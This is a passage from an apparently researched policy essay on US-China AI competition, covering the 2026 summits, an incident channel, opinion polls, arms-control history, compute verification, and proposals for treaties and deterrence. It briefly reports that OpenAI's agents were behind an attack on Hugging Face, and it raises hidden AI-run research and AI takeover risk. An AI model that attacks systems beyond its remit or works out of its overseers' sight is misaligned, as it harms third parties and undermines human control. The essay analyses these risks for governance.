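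The Chinese government's actions on chips are better evidence of its plans for AGI than anyone's speeches. It had advised companies against buying H200 chips, and Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them. A government rushing to build AGI would probably have bought all it could. Building a domestic chip industry first would make more sense to a government that expected a long contest. The low orders are therefore evidence against a rush to AGI, but not against a plan to overtake the United States later.

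The essayist Richard Hanania asks why China isn't already slowing AI down, given how readily it uses state power against things it considers harmful. Its leaders may not believe that superintelligence is close, or they may believe it and fear falling further behind. They may also think that their companies, which are short of chips and have to follow American firms, are not the source of the danger. If they doubt that superintelligence is coming, they are less likely to race for it, but they would also see little reason to sign a treaty against it.

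China's aims could also change quickly. Di published his essay in September 2025, before the recent acceleration. The same general-purpose models serve both strategies, so companies that build them for factories and hospitals would already have much of what they would need if Beijing decided to pursue AGI.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, but by the end of November they had agreed on little about AI. The table lists what they agreed on and who confirmed it.

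| Summit | What they agreed about AI | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold talks between the two governments | China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September | To set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| Shenzhen, November | To cooperate more on AI | China, in writing |
| Shenzhen, November | To keep people involved in major military decisions | Bessent, in an interview |

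The foreign ministry announced the first agreement a few days after the May summit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Trump and Xi agreed to establish the dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump prefers the term because "artificial" sounds fake to him. The White House said Xi had agreed to use it, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the ordinary term.

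The name could cause trouble in negotiations because an agreement about "SI incidents" might cover any AI system or only systems far more capable than people. The two governments would need to specify which.

Bessent raised expectations for Shenzhen in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Mint reported that Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

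That meeting produced little. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and they agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the incident channel nor any exchange of testing methods. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and noted that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule.

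The most notable result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent also described the promise more narrowly. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That version would let a commander launch a swarm of drones that choose their own targets. It would apparently have allowed the Minab school strike too, since American officials ordered the campaign. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that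 without clear rules about which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in writing that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The later Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of force but is less firm. Neither promise limits how capable AI can become.

### What the incident channel covers

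People have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

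Specialists told VOA how alerts between the two governments might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

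Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack shows why, since OpenAI took four days after the attack became public to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing during those four days, and Beijing might have blamed American spies.

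Even a prompt explanation might not convince anyone, because a spy agency caught spying would also say that an AI system did it by accident. Beijing would want technical proof, such as the AI agents' records, and those could reveal what an unreleased American model can do. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

The channel could keep a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict, which is one of the dangers of a race. It sets no limit on training or on the use of AI to build better AI, and it gives neither country a way to inspect the other's laboratories. It would do little about deliberate attacks, since a government that had ordered one would not report it.

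Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks these results may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow. China is behind, but close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied for now if each side explained how it sees the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. That goal is realistic, but it falls far short of a joint limit on the pace of AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

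Other governments have asked for more. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed it. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Such efforts can set standards for other countries, but without the United States and China they cannot determine whether the AI race slows down.

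### What the public wants

Americans seem to favor caution on AI much more than their president does. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, surveyed 3,128 adults. Given a choice between two policies, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the rules.

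But in the same survey, about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least three in five people held both views. Gallup did not make them choose, so politicians on either side of the debate can quote the survey. Gallup asked about rules that might slow AI as a side effect, and someone could support those and still oppose a deliberate pause.

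In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults more directly about superintelligence. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it had an interest in the result. The condition "until it is proven safe" also makes agreement easy, because few people would choose to build something unsafe.

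These surveys leave out the choice at the centre of the race argument. A pollster could ask separately whether the United States should slow down if China does the same, and whether it should slow down even if China takes the lead. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. If a question mentions China without saying what China would do, people make their own assumptions. A fall in support might then mean that they feared China more than AI, or only that they assumed China would cheat.

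Chinese respondents tend to be more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was about products, and someone who likes a translation app may still want limits on superintelligence. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The Chinese government can change its AI policy without having to win an election.

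All three surveys came before the incidents of 2026, which have probably changed some minds. Such polls show that an American president could find support for slowing AI down. They are much weaker evidence that voters would keep supporting a slowdown once opponents could point to a new Chinese model at the top of the rankings.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think that warning of a race helps bring it about. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talking about AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages governments to see each other's progress as a threat. American officials have since given China reasons to worry. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first, and the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

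Game theory supports part of this claim. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to pause too. Suppose Chinese leaders think the United States is 50% likely to pause, and then hear a president say he will never slow down. If they reason as in the example at the start of this section, they lower their estimate to 40%, and racing becomes their better choice, even if the president was only bluffing to get better terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speech would not change their choice.

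It is harder to show that this has happened. Beijing's anger at Amodei suggests that talk of keeping China behind can spoil a proposal for cooperation. But he also asked for real limits on its chips, and China would have objected to those however he phrased the request. In 2017, years before the present argument, China set a goal of leading AI innovation. Companies in both countries would compete for customers even if no politician mentioned a race.

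Hostile language has not prevented talks either. Bessent said nothing else would matter if China won, and within three weeks the two governments had agreed on the incident channel. Officials on each side presumably discount some of what the other side says to its domestic audience. They would have to discount reassuring speeches too, so a politician who stopped talking about a race while tightening chip controls would probably not reassure Beijing much.

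## Past arms races and treaties, and whether a mutual slowdown could be checked

The last premise of the race argument is that no agreement can keep a rival from taking the lead. Some governments have cheated on arms treaties on a huge scale. But governments have also made the expensive mistake of racing against enemies who were far behind or had already given up.

### The German bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and refugee physicists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. The Manhattan Project that followed cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*.

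Germany was hardly racing. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists kept working on a small reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its own bomb in 1949.

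It was still reasonable to start the bomb project. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* points out that the war would surely have gone differently if Germany had built the bomb first, though it is less clear that coming second mattered much in the Cold War. But little changed once the Americans learned the truth about Germany's program. By then the project had factories, a large staff and a new purpose in the war against Japan. This should worry people about AI, because a country that raced to build AGI for fear of China might also carry on after learning that China wasn't racing.

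### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

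The missile gap was in America's favour. Spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. Khrushchev had been bluffing, but the bluff had already led Kennedy to speed up the American missile programme, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev tried to make up for his weakness by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war in 1962. The Soviet Union then built the large force that Americans had wrongly believed it already had.

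### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons, and many officials thought such weapons had little military use, so they were not very worried about cheating.

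The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

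So one side cheated for about 20 years without the other finding proof. The cheater gained little, since American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Supporters of the race argument can reply that superintelligence might be far more useful than anthrax, and they would be right to worry about a treaty this weak.

### A treaty with inspectors at the factory gate

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach Western Europe's capitals within minutes. The United States responded by deploying its own missiles in Europe. Many Americans doubted that the Soviet Union would honour any agreement, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in 1983. Four years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

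By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Each country had handed over a list of its missiles and bases, which the other checked on site, sometimes at short notice. American inspectors also lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and examined what left it. The factory was still making a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so the inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20s were shipped out with the permitted missiles.

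The treaty did not last. Inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019, partly because China had never been bound by the treaty and was building such missiles. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons worked for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

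### Two opposite mistakes

Americans overestimated a rival in the first two cases and underestimated one in the third. Better information would have helped in all three. Satellites disproved the missile gap within about a year, and inspectors at Biopreparat might have found what only a defector revealed. Verification therefore protects a country both from racing needlessly and from trusting a rival that is cheating.

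The United States could be overestimating China's pursuit of AGI or missing a secret programme. Chan, like Di, thinks that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If so, Americans who warn of a Chinese sprint are repeating the mistake of the missile gap. But Biopreparat showed that a military programme can look civilian. This makes it only partly reassuring that, as the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues, China's most advanced AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army. These companies also publish so many of their best models, which is a better reason to doubt that they are a front for a secret sprint.

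### How AI differs from missiles

Governments owned the missiles they destroyed under the INF Treaty, but private companies own most of the data centres in the United States. The US government would therefore need laws, and probably court victories, before it could let Chinese inspectors in.

A missile also has no civilian use, and scrapping one saves money. The chips that train a dangerous model can also run commercial services or help design medicines, so banning them all would give up far too much. Inspectors would have to check how people use the chips, which is harder than checking that a missile no longer exists, and they might see valuable trade secrets.

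Software is even harder to check because people can copy it. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy, so no inspector could prove that a country had deleted every copy. But using a model at scale or training its successor still takes many chips, which are physical objects that a few factories make. Checking frontier AI is therefore more like monitoring nuclear material than searching for a bioweapons laboratory. It would become more like searching for a laboratory if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less compute.

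### Finding and watching the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as among the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that known chips are used only as the agreement allows.

New chips are the easiest to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a registered data centre. China's own chip factories would have to accept the same inspections. If a country refused, Koopmanschap and Barten think the others could stop production at the few essential plants, though this would not work on plants inside that country.

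Finding existing chips is harder. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers used public records to trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are, and some owners have tried hard to hide their identities. Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that smugglers were moving Nvidia's H100 chips into China on a large scale by early 2024. Journalists found eight smuggling networks that each claimed a deal worth more than $100 million.

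Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how people use them. A country could register each large data centre, admit inspectors and install cameras. Devices attached to the chips would measure their power use and network traffic, which can help distinguish training from serving customers. Developers would keep records of each declared training run, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of it to see whether they got the same results. If a developer had falsified 5% of the pieces, a check of 60 would find at least one false piece about 95% of the time. These checks would not detect a training run on undeclared chips.

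An agreement could protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview researchers, since people can reveal what machines miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Miles Brundage co-wrote, lists six largely independent approaches: security features built into chips, two kinds of attached monitor and three that rely on people. If the six were fully independent and each missed a violation half the time, all of them would miss it less than 2% of the time. But a determined government could probably defeat several at once, for instance by controlling both the staff and the building.

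### What is ready now

Inspectors, satellites and production records could do much of the checking today. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical access can often replace them. For example, an inspector who can enter a data centre and confirm that the power is off does not need chips with built-in monitoring. Verifying a pause this way is costly because the owner earns nothing from chips that are switched off.

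The tools for checking an agreement while the chips keep working are not ready yet. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects suitable monitoring equipment for data centres within one to two years. Chips that can securely classify their own work will probably take several years. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, these tools still need significant development before governments could rely on them. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that research now could make a later agreement cheaper and less of a security risk, but they see severe political obstacles to checking AI inside weapons.

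The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. This would cost very little and would not require either government to agree to a slowdown first. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September does not provide for such work.

### What inspectors could miss

Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 *H100-equivalents*, the computing power of that many H100 chips. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. Below that size, sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. This limit rests on one study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though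 they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public researchers can, but they haven't said so publicly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, concluded in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that a training operation spread across many small sites to evade a pause was highly unlikely to stay secret.

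Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because researchers can develop them with few chips. In a LessWrong post on cheating, MIRI cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Better algorithms also make old limits obsolete. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, as it has in the past, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and inspectors would need to watch sites hundreds of times smaller.

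One way to check a slowdown is to watch the researchers. MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important people stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at only about a third of the present speed. Inspectors could interview such people or work alongside them, as resident government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising methods of this general kind. But MIRI's estimate depends on people still doing most of the research. If AI agents take it over, a hidden data centre could carry on research with no human staff to report it.

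### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty designed around these limits. The United States and China would lead it, and each could check the other's compliance. Other countries would join, under pressure if necessary.

The draft has these main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ requires approval and monitoring.
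- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- People may keep using existing models and developing safe, specialised ones, such as software for self-driving cars.

The first limit is strict, since DeepSeek needed about four times that much compute to train R1. Three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, so supporters of a treaty disagree about whether it should stop models like today's or only much larger ones.

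The halt could last decades, until alignment researchers had a long record of success and experts broadly agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues chose a long halt because they think alignment may be very hard, and they want it soon because a treaty would be much harder to enforce once AI can do AI research. They acknowledge that people would lose some benefits of AI, inspections could leak secrets, governments could abuse their new powers, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They believe that racing to superintelligence would be worse in every important way, including the concentration of power.

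They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign. When critics object that China would cheat, MIRI replies that leaders who believed in the danger would insist on intrusive inspections and punish violations severely, if necessary by destroying the violator's data centres. That may be true, but it assumes agreement about how great the danger is, and people disagree about that. A government that put the risk at 2% would not fight a war over a data centre, and its rivals would know that.

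*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports its claim of danger much more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best way to avert it and that one is needed now. The draft treaty partly fills this gap by explaining why weaker measures might fail, but it gives less evidence that governments could keep up such a strict regime for decades.

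### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a slowdown that never becomes a permanent halt. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects to happen. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The United States and China begin by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same speed, and companies continue to train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s the countries pause development once AI is as capable as the most brilliant people. Millions or billions of these systems, confined to secure data centres,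 spend years working on alignment and other problems. China agrees to the deal because it shares some American fears and, since it is losing the race, benefits from an enforced tie.

Plan A gives people much more of what they want from AI than MIRI's treaty does, so it should be easier to win support for. But Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a collapse of the plan would be dangerous, because it halts improvements in software while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year before the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033, at 25 times the speed, and about 14 hours in 2040, at 625 times the speed.

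To prevent this, each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips in them would also need regular permission from the other country to keep running. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat in time. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres and lose its own in return. Each side would also have to destroy factories that could quickly rebuild them, and a president who hesitated for a few days might be too late. Forethought would limit new hardware first and let software improve slowly, since adding chips later is easier than persuading people to scrap them.

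Forethought also worries that Plan A would bring China nearly level in chips and completely level in algorithms, which companies would have to publish. If the deal then failed, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. This is the most serious objection for anyone who accepts the race argument. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan overall, and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

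In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the AI 2040 scenario makes politics look too easy. An American president cannot simply command private companies, Congress and the courts for a decade. The INF Treaty lasted through six presidencies, but very few people depended on intermediate-range missiles for their income.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals are unlikely to trust a moratorium, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities it would ban and, without verification, each side would assume the other was cheating. Instead of a treaty, they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing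 this should deter every state from trying.

The sabotage could range from covert interference to an open attack on data centres. To keep a small step from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and be more open about their work. They think these threats already exist to some extent, because no great power would do nothing while a rival prepared to overpower it.

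MAIM has a clear advantage over a treaty because nobody has to sign it. But rivals would still need much the same information about each other, without the right to collect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites may be able to detect the training of a huge model, but they can't detect a better algorithm.

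False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose a rival is close to superintelligence in 2% of years, and intelligence agencies judge correctly 90% of the time whether it is. Only about 16% of alarms would be correct. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no immediate threat, as an American government might have done if it had acted on the missile gap.

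*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. It is also not obvious when an attack would become justified.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that measures to stabilise those threats would make them less dangerous. This is a fair defence of preparing for such a crisis, but a less persuasive reason to prefer deterrence to a treaty, because inspectors would make false alarms less likely under either. Deterrence and a treaty can also work together. MIRI's treaty and Plan A both rely, as a last resort, on a threat to destroy a violator's computers, but they would let inspectors gather evidence first.

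### What a cheat could gain

Suppose both countries stop developing more capable models and one secretly carries on. Its gain depends on how much compute it can hide and how long it takes to be found out. Parrack's estimate that research speed rises with the square root of compute gives a rough figure. If a leading company used a million H100-equivalents for research before the pause, which is an invented but plausible number, then:

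months gained = months undetected × √(hidden chips / 1,000,000)

A month gained is a month of progress at the company's old speed. The table also shows how long the hidden chips would take to train one model with 10²⁶ calculations, about the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The training time is based on each chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to train one such model | Gained in 6 months | Gained in 2 years | Gained in 5 years |
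|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 0.2 months | 0.8 months | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 0.6 months | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 1.9 months | 7.6 months | 19 months |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 4.2 months | 17 months | 42 months |

A cluster too small for satellites to spot would gain little in two years. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and the top of that range would be dangerous if one government controlled all of them. The square-root rule may overstate a cheater's progress. If research speed were proportional to compute, a project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain 2.4 months in two years instead of 7.6. A secret project would also struggle to recruit, and a Chinese one could no longer copy new American models. But a stolen algorithm or a good AI researcher could make a secret project much faster.

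AI Futures Project thinks a project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On today's count, 1.5% is about 300,000 chips, which by the square-root rule could do research at 55% of the old speed. The group thinks that without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Its estimate of more than a decade therefore holds only if hidden projects are much slower than the rule implies. *Additional research for Plan A* says team members had different intuitions about this and remain quite uncertain.

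An American lead at the start of the pause would protect the United States against Chinese cheating. If the United States were seven months ahead and China gained 7.6 months over two years with 100,000 hidden chips, the two would end up about level. Under Plan A, China would already have caught up openly, so the same cheating would put it well ahead. A freeze at present levels is riskier for China, because any American gains from cheating would add to an existing lead, so China needs good inspections at least as much as the United States does.

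The chance of detection matters as much as the number of chips. If inspectors had a 40% chance of finding a hidden project each year, it would survive two years 36% of the time and five years 8% of the time. Even after the project was found, the honest side would need time to catch up. If both sides had started level, and the honest side resumed research with its million chips while the cheat kept using its 100,000, closing a gap of 7.6 would take about 11 months. It would take longer if the cheat also brought its declared chips back into use.

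The threat of punishment can deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses the standard condition that the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. With a 64% chance of detection over two years, the penalty has to be more than about 1.6 times the gain. Sanctions or losing access to chips might outweigh a few months of progress but would not outweigh permanent dominance, so inspectors have to find the project before it can achieve that dominance.

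The time a hidden project would need to reach superintelligence depends mostly on when the pause begins. If superintelligence is five years away at the pre-pause pace, a project with 100,000 hidden chips needs about 16 years, and one with 500,000 needs seven. If it is only one year away, the smaller project needs about three years and the larger one about 17 months.
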